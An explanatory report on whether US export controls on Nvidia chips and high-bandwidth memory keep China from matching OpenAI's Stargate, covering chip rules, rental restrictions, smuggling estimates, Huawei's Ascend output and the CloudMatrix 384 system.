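# US chip export controls and China's ability to match Stargate

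## What Stargate is, and which Nvidia chips China can buy or rent

Stargate is a $500 billion programme in which ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank are building AI data centres across the United States. These hold AI chips (also called accelerators), which are processors designed to train and run AI models. Most of the strongest come from Nvidia, a US company. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the best chips to China, and since November 2026 it has also restricted renting them to Chinese companies from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

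Whether US export controls keep China from matching Stargate depends largely on how much computing power Chinese companies can get, compared with Stargate's size. The rules have left them more ways to get Nvidia computing power than you would expect from a list of banned chips.

### Stargate's size and progress

*OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey published in April by the research institute Epoch AI, counts seven US sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts (GW) by 2029. New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 11 GW. Epoch AI expects the finished sites to hold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly as much AI computing power as the world had at the end of 2025.

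Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has become a standard unit for measuring computing power. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each one to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is about 1,979 trillion operations per second. Each building at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, holds about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Together they equal 127,000 H100s, so each Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half H100s. The unit ignores how fast a chip can reach its memory or exchange data with neighbouring chips, which is a serious omission for some of the chips sold to China.

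Abilene is the only site in operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that, as of 1 November 2026, it has 1.019 million H100-equivalents, 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power (electricity for the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads) and a capital cost of $31.2 billion, or about $30,600 per H100-equivalent, buildings included. Workers began clearing the land in the spring of 2024, and the first building was running by late September 2025. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI assumes that the last two followed by November because in March they looked about as far along as an earlier building had seven months before it opened. The confirmed figure is therefore 764,000 H100-equivalents, and the full million is a reasonable extrapolation.

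The other six sites were under construction when Epoch AI surveyed them in April. The power figures below cover whole facilities, including cooling, so Abilene is listed at 1.2 GW.

| Site | Planned power (GW) | Planned H100-equivalents (millions) | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 1.0 | Four of eight buildings running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | 4.2 | First of ten buildings getting its roof |
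| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | 4.6 | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | 2.5 | Steel frame and roof of first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 2.6 | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | 2.9 | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | under 0.3 | Some land cleared |

The rows add up to about 18 million H100-equivalents, a little short of Epoch AI's round figure of 20 million. Abilene gets about 0.8 million H100-equivalents from each gigawatt, while the later sites are listed at about 2.1 million per gigawatt because Epoch AI projects that AI hardware will be more efficient by the time they open. The total could fall short if chips improve less than projected or if less is built. OpenAI has already dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW, Lordstown has banned future data centres, and most of the money and equipment still has to be found. As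 of late 2026, Stargate consists of one campus with about a twentieth of the computing power planned for the whole project.

### The parts of an AI chip that the rules measure

The two main parts of an AI chip such as the H100 are the logic die, a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The memory holds the model's numbers and feeds them to the logic die very fast. When a job needs more than one chip, as all large training runs do, the rate at which the chips can pass data to each other also matters.

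A regulator can limit any of the three, and a chip designer will look for whichever one is unrestricted. This explains much of the history of the Nvidia rules.

### From the A800 to the H20

The first controls came in October 2022, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of two thresholds. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the first as a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The second was an arithmetic score of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, had a transfer rate of exactly 600 GB/s and a score of 4,992. The new H100 far exceeded both thresholds.

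The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. Chinese companies could legally buy these chips for about a year. The slower links made large training runs harder to organise but did not prevent them.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with rules that, in BIS's own description, reinforce the controls of the year before. The transfer rate dropped out of the test. What remained was total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it handles. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

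989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP in both formats, so a seller can't lower the score by quoting a different one. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a lower tier starting at a TPP of 2,400, and a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. Without this second measure, a customer could have bought many small, efficient chips that were each under the TPP threshold and combined them.

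Nvidia's answer was the H20, which does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

The H20's total processing performance is just under the 2,400 threshold. Because its die is large, about 814 square millimetres, its performance density is 2.9, also just under the 3.2 at which a chip in its performance class would have needed a licence. Measured by arithmetic performance, the H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents.

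For running models, that number is misleading. The 2023 rules didn't limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 about 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s), compared with the H100's 3.35. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. Those rates are also the maximum number of tokens per second each chip can produce for a single user, so the H20 is faster for this task.

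The H20 loses its lead over the H100 when many people use the model at once. The chip can read the parameters once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with every user, and the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit sooner. By this simple estimate, which leaves out the memory each conversation needs, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 simultaneous requests. Beyond that the H100 is faster, and can become nearly seven times as fast. Training resembles serving many users at once, because the chip processes large batches of text together. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for much of the work of serving users, especially where answers have to come quickly.

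US officials tightened controls on memory in stages. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory itself to the control list (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its links to other chips. In July, the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, so the ban on the H20 lasted about three months.

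### The H200 and its terms of sale

A much larger concession followed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but better memory, with a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. Its TPP is more than six times the H20's.

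BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant gave a strong reason for approval. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. Both limits are a little above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, a rival to Nvidia's chips with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, and well below those of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

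| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rate to other chips (GB/s) | Treatment under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | Barred from October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 | Barred from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 | Sold until October 2023, then barred |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | Designed for the 2023 rules; licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 | Case by case from January 2026 |
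| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Barred |

The conditions are mostly about supply. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer or take up factory capacity that US customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen who uses the chips, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers. If American buyers move to Blackwell, as Stargate has, and stop buying the H200, the number of H200s that China may buy stops growing.

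The January rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted to buy H200s for its own data centre in, say, Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. BIS (2026) repeated in May 2026 guidance that the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Such a company could, however, rent the chips instead of owning them.

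### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Renting was legal because BIS had long read the word "export" to exclude providing computing power through the cloud. It reached this conclusion in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian or Japanese operator could therefore buy the newest Nvidia chips, including those that no Chinese company may own, and let a Chinese laboratory train models on them over the internet.

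BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that on 19 November 2026, when it appeared in the Federal Register and took effect. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to a data centre that takes on such customers later. BIS will decide on applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

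"Significant" has a number. As the law firm explains in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control applies above 12 million TPP, added up across all the chips that serve such customers in one data centre or in several linked ones. Dividing by the H100's score gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

or, for the B200, about 333 chips. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough for experiments or for a modest service. Nobody can assemble anything like Abilene from allowances of this size, since it would take more than 1,300 separate, unlinked data centres.

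The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the customer is a US company, because BIS sees a high risk there that chips will be passed on. It narrows how chip designers from restricted countries can have advanced chips made abroad, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. In early December the rule was unchanged since publication, and public comments were open until 19 January. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how linked sites are added up, and calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past rentals contestable.

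The rule has a gap because it covers only exports, and a chip that stays in the United States is not exported. Chinese companies may still build data centres on US soil and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

*China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that, within days of the rule, at least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to South-East Asia, and bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre meant for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, warned investors of delays. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It is too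 early to say how much of this business has been cancelled and how much is waiting for licences.

### How much Nvidia computing power China has

The H200 should have been the largest legal source in 2026, but it has contributed much less than the rule allows. The main obstacle has been the Chinese government, which has urged companies to buy Chinese-made chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report of 5 November cited by Kok and colleagues. Nvidia has confirmed that it stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it held some US licences. Those 600,000 chips would equal about 60% of Abilene, or 3% of Stargate as planned. China turned them down after the United States had agreed to sell them, so their absence should not be credited to US export controls.

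Chinese firms have gained more from renting capacity abroad. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, projected that this capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The first figure is about equal to Abilene's capacity, and the second would have been about a seventh of Stargate's, from rented chips alone. The rule puts that growth at risk. The existing million is less exposed for now, because operators have until February and may get licences.

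The two estimates should be combined with some caution, because they come from different analysts who may count different things. If 1 million H100-equivalents is 30% of the total, Chinese firms have about 3.3 million, of which about 2.3 million are inside China. The total is a sixth of the amount planned for Stargate.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China. That much IT power would provide about 1.9 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all as efficient as Abilene's, or about 1.2 million if they were all H100s, which draw about 1.3 kilowatts each including their share of the server. Either total is more than Abilene's, and would mean that Chinese companies obtained more Nvidia computing power against the rules than Beijing turned away at the border.

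The public evidence for the 1.5 GW estimate is trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, and SemiAnalysis finds at least about $11 billion of such trade in 2026 that it takes to be AI servers. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatch is normal, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. They think much of the trade is AI hardware because the average price is between $350,000 and $450,000 a unit, more than any ordinary server costs. This is good evidence of a large trade but weaker support for the full 1.5 GW. At Abilene's cost per H100-equivalent, $11 billion buys about 360,000 H100-equivalents, so most of the estimate has to rest on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data about the supply chain.

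The smuggling estimate is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Between 1.2 and 1.9 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be at least half of the 2.3 million inside China, leaving only 0.4 to 1.1 million to account for years of legal H800 and H20 sales and all the chips Chinese companies have made. Either the smuggling estimate is too high or, perhaps more likely, the total is too low because firms do not report chips they are not supposed to have.

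Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (Euronews, *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China?*, 2026). Its board now has a separate committee that oversees export compliance and national security risks, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Kok and colleagues. Nvidia has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. If that halt holds and BIS grants few licences for rentals, Chinese companies will depend much more on chips made at home. Those chips would have a lot to replace, since Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, by Wang's figure.

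## High-bandwidth memory and the number of chips Huawei can make

Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and smartphones, is also China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. Huawei's Ascend chips combine logic dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or a slower substitute, and since 2025 the memory has been harder to get than the dies.

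### What the HBM control covers

An HBM stack consists of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with tiny vertical wires running through them. A packaging plant places the stacks right beside the logic die so that thousands of connections can link them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make 97% of the world's HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

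BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with its memory controls. They now need a licence to send China any HBM with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. This includes HBM2 and all later generations. The rule also applies to memory that foreign companies make with US technology, Covington notes, so it binds the two Korean makers.

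The export controls have an exception for older HBM, below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, if a company from the United States or an allied country sells it directly to the chip's designer. Huawei cannot use this exception because it is on the Entity List, the US government's list of companies that need a licence for most American technology.

The control applies only to memory sold on its own. Memory inside a finished AI chip falls under the chip rules, so a Chinese buyer of Nvidia's H200 would legally receive HBM3E, which nobody may ship to China separately. AI Frontiers describes a less legal way to get HBM into China as part of another product. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, which then went to China, where the memory could be removed.

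### Dies from TSMC and SMIC, memory from Samsung

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. A shortage of either part limits how many chips Huawei can make, even if it has plenty of the other.

Many of the dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. US rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but Huawei ordered them through an intermediary, Sophgo. Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

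Huawei's other source is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. US and allied controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip. It makes 7 nm-class chips on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slow and causes defects. Large dies suffer most. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the share of dies that work (the yield) drops exponentially with area:

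yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would have a yield of about 18%. The newer Ascend 950's dies are about 400 square millimetres and would have a yield of 35%. Huawei probably made them smaller to raise the yield.

Even with these poor yields, SMIC has spare capacity. Patel and colleagues forecast that it could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies, of which about 50 would work. Epoch AI expects roughly a million 950s for the year, which would need about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of that capacity.

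Chris McGuire is less confident in SMIC in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think-tank. He points out that the 950 has a lower total processing performance than its predecessor, the 910C. He suspects that SMIC cannot make strong chips in quantity and that TSMC made most or all of the earlier dies. A teardown did find TSMC dies in the 910C. But a company would also choose a smaller die, like the 950's, if it wanted more working chips from a mediocre process, so the 950's specifications don't prove that McGuire is right.

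For HBM, Huawei had no domestic supplier to turn to, and Chinese companies bought as much as they could before the control took hold. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the single month between the rule's announcement and the compliance date. At eight stacks a chip:

13,000,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs

The real number is smaller, because some of the stacks went to other companies and some chips fail in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that one packaged chip in five doesn't work. On those assumptions, Huawei had used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025, and the remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 more 910Cs. In its first year, the HBM control therefore had little effect on Huawei's output. Its effect begins in 2026, as the stockpile runs out.

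### Estimates of Huawei's output

Published estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | none |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | under 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates differ partly because they count different chips. Patel and colleagues include chips with TSMC dies and about 150,000 older Ascends, mostly the single-die 910B. McGuire counts only 910Cs for 2025, takes his median from the top of the range given by people familiar with Huawei's plans, and doubles it for the aggressive case. The Commerce Department's number is plausible if it means chips made entirely in China, but it is hard to reconcile with the dies and memory Huawei is known to have had if it means everything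 Huawei shipped. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues' figure of about that size was for chips with Chinese-made HBM in 2026.

Epoch AI worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source in 2026 and which chip could use it. The last column of the table below converts the results into H100-equivalents, counting a 950 as about 0.5 and a 910C as about 0.8.

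| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or freed by smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker, and XMC is a smaller one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. A year of Ascend production is also less than the 1.02 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene alone, though it is more than the 764,000 that Oracle has confirmed there.

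The model's total of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. This gives the model some support, but the two figures aren't fully independent, because half of the chips in the model are 950PRs, and Epoch AI took their number from a press report of Huawei's plans. The estimate of smuggled HBM is weaker still, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It treated unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors suspected of smuggling as sales of HBM to China, then converted that revenue into gigabytes at $15 each. But smuggled memory accounts for only about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips, so even a large error in that estimate would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia.

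Measuring Ascends in H100-equivalents probably overstates their performance, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and uses the hardware less efficiently. According to McGuire, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Based on peak arithmetic speed alone, the figure would be about 80%.

### The Ascend 950PR's cheaper memory

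Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, with enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Their forecast for Chinese HBM was about right if Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is correct, but they underestimated Huawei's total production, mainly because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM.

The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but reads it at 1.6 TB/s, half the 910C's rate. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

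Slow memory has little effect on prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the whole prompt at once, because arithmetic speed is the limit there. It slows decoding much more, when the model writes its answer token by token. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has the same logic dies with 144 GB of memory at 4 TB/s. There is also a 96 GB version, which Epoch AI assumes for 2026. Splitting the work between the two chips lets Huawei serve models with less HBM, although a customer who needs fast answers still needs 950DTs.

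### Prices and reports since September 2026

Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% in the autumn and told customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose, according to a Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's model for 2026, but it is equivalent to only about 80,000 H100s, or a twelfth of Abilene's computing power.

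Huawei says it designed the 950's memory itself but has said little about who makes it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. This casts doubt on the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese HBM. Either CXMT and XMC are supplying more than is publicly known, or the memory is foreign, or the chips don't exist yet. Leaving these chips out would lower the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

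Huawei has also announced that in February 2027 it will present an HBM design with a data interface 4,096 bits wide, twice the width in the current HBM4 standard (Faisal, 2026, *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*). TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) likewise reports twice the density of data pins. More pins would let Huawei get high bandwidth from slower memory dies. But Huawei's problem is that it has too little HBM, and a conference paper does not show that anyone can make this design in quantity.

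### The gap per chip

Nvidia's chips are much faster at arithmetic than Huawei's, and the gap will grow in the short run according to both companies' published roadmaps. On 4-bit numbers, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300, the strongest Blackwell chip, at 13.5 petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) and Huawei's Ascend 950 at 2, so the B300 is nearly seven times as fast. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, does about 35 petaflops, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027.

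That forecast may slightly underestimate Huawei's progress. On 17 September its rotating chairman, David Wang, said that the Ascend 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). McGuire used an earlier roadmap that put the 960 in the fourth quarter. If the 960 doubles the 950's speed, as Huawei plans, Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960 from early 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would then come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024.

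Huawei has few ways to make its chips faster. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. Most of the planned fourfold performance gain from the 950 to the 970 must therefore come from putting more silicon into each package, which makes each failed package cost more.

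### More HBM from CXMT

The most obvious solution is for CXMT to make the memory. It has begun producing HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Popa reported in late October that CXMT would start limited production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

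CXMT also has a financial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT had an operating margin of about 70% while selling almost no HBM. Its stock market prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect government pressure to make CXMT use more wafers for HBM each year. They put its monthly use at about 5,000 wafers in late 2025 and forecast 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028.

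Epoch AI started from these wafer estimates but assumed that CXMT reaches each year's rate only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. These assumptions cut the estimate for 2026 by three-quarters. They also mean that output should jump in 2027 even if CXMT adds no more capacity. AI Frontiers gives a much higher estimate for 2026, about 7 million stacks from all Chinese makers, enough for 600,000 chips. The reports from October and November fit Epoch AI's estimate better.

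With Chinese HBM as its only supply, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about one Abilene a year. Its share of Nvidia's output would stay around 1% through that year, because Nvidia is growing too. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM and its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

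By 2028 Huawei's weaker chips hold it back almost as much as its smaller supply of memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for decoding, Huawei does better and rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's output to 3.2%.

Estimates for 2030 are less certain. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese factories process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Other memory makers would have to contribute. YMTC is one candidate. It plans to use half of a new plant for DRAM and is moving into HBM assembly, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028 but close to the planned total for Stargate. The estimate is rough, because some analysts project only 1.4 million wafers a month for 2030 and Huawei has not published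 specifications for the chip that Epoch AI assumes.

### Smuggling and slower memory

Chinese companies still get some foreign HBM. Wang and colleagues describe shipments through offices and partner companies abroad, some as partly assembled modules from which the buyer can recover the memory. Epoch AI tested an extreme case for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers, an amount Epoch AI calls implausible. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and Popa reports that the unofficial price can be several times the normal one.

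Slower memory may be the more practical route. If Huawei made only chips like the 950PR, HBM would no longer limit it, and SMIC's capacity would matter more. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC will have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027. A quarter of them, at 50 working dies each, would yield 6 million 950PRs a year, or about 3 million H100-equivalents before packaging losses. That is several times what Chinese HBM allows, but the chips would be slow at decoding. Huawei would also have to take their memory from CXMT's supply for phones and servers during a worldwide shortage. Its roadmap through 2029 shows no sign of such a plan, and Nvidia could also adopt any software that made slow memory more useful.

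### Stacked logic from 2030

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of 5 nm-class transistors would fit nearly twice as many into the same area, and signals could travel a short distance between layers instead of across the die. Huawei is using LogicFolding first in a 2026 phone chip, for which it reports a 54% gain in density. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

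AI chips are much harder to stack because their dies are larger. With the same defect rate as before, about half of two-layer stacks of the 137-square-millimetre phone die would work. For 800-square-millimetre dies, the share falls below 2%, even before counting bonding failures. Heat is also a problem because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds.

The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. By then Nvidia should have been selling Feynman, its own stacked generation on a 1.6 nm-class process, for about two years. Epoch AI finds that US controls let China buy most of the equipment for bonding two layers but restrict some of the tools Huawei would need to improve yields and add a third layer.

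## CloudMatrix 384, a large system of weaker chips

Huawei makes up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. CloudMatrix 384, which it introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's competing system, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system is faster overall but needs more than five times as many chips and about four times as much electricity.

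### How Huawei connects 384 chips

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Huawei, describe the design in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The system fills 16 racks. Twelve hold 32 AI chips each, and the other four hold only network switches.

The 384 AI chips sit in 48 servers, with eight in each. Each server also has seven switch chips, each with 16 links to the switch racks. The racks contain 112 more switch chips, each with 48 ports, one for every server. Data can therefore get from any server to any other through a single switch in the racks. The links leaving a server have as much capacity as the network inside it, so the network is non-blocking, meaning that all 384 chips can send data at full speed at once. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the delay is less than a microsecond longer.

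Huawei has to use optical links to cover the distance between racks. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, or 18 for every AI chip. Nvidia announced a similar machine with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because the transceivers and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had more reason to accept these drawbacks because it couldn't get a faster chip.

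### Why the system suits models with many experts

A system's scale-up domain is the set of chips that share its fastest network. In the current GB300 version of the NVL72, each chip can send 900 GB/s to the other chips in its rack but only 100 GB/s beyond it, according to Epoch AI. A chip in CloudMatrix 384 can send only about 400 GB/s, but it can reach 383 others at that speed.

A large domain is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses eight out of 256. A chip that holds several experts has to read them all from memory and run them one after another. When the experts are spread over hundreds of chips, each chip reads and runs only one, and all the chips work at the same time. This requires more communication, because each token's data has to travel to the chips that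 hold its experts and back.

DeepSeek itself runs the model on Nvidia H800s. For decoding, it spreads the experts over 144 chips in 18 servers, so much of the traffic has to use the slower network between servers. On CloudMatrix 384, Zuo and colleagues spread them over 320 logic dies, or 160 chips, with exactly one expert (or a copy of one) on each die. All the traffic stays on the fast network. Epoch AI notes that most of the messages are also tiny, so how quickly a chip can send and receive them matters more than how much data its links can carry.

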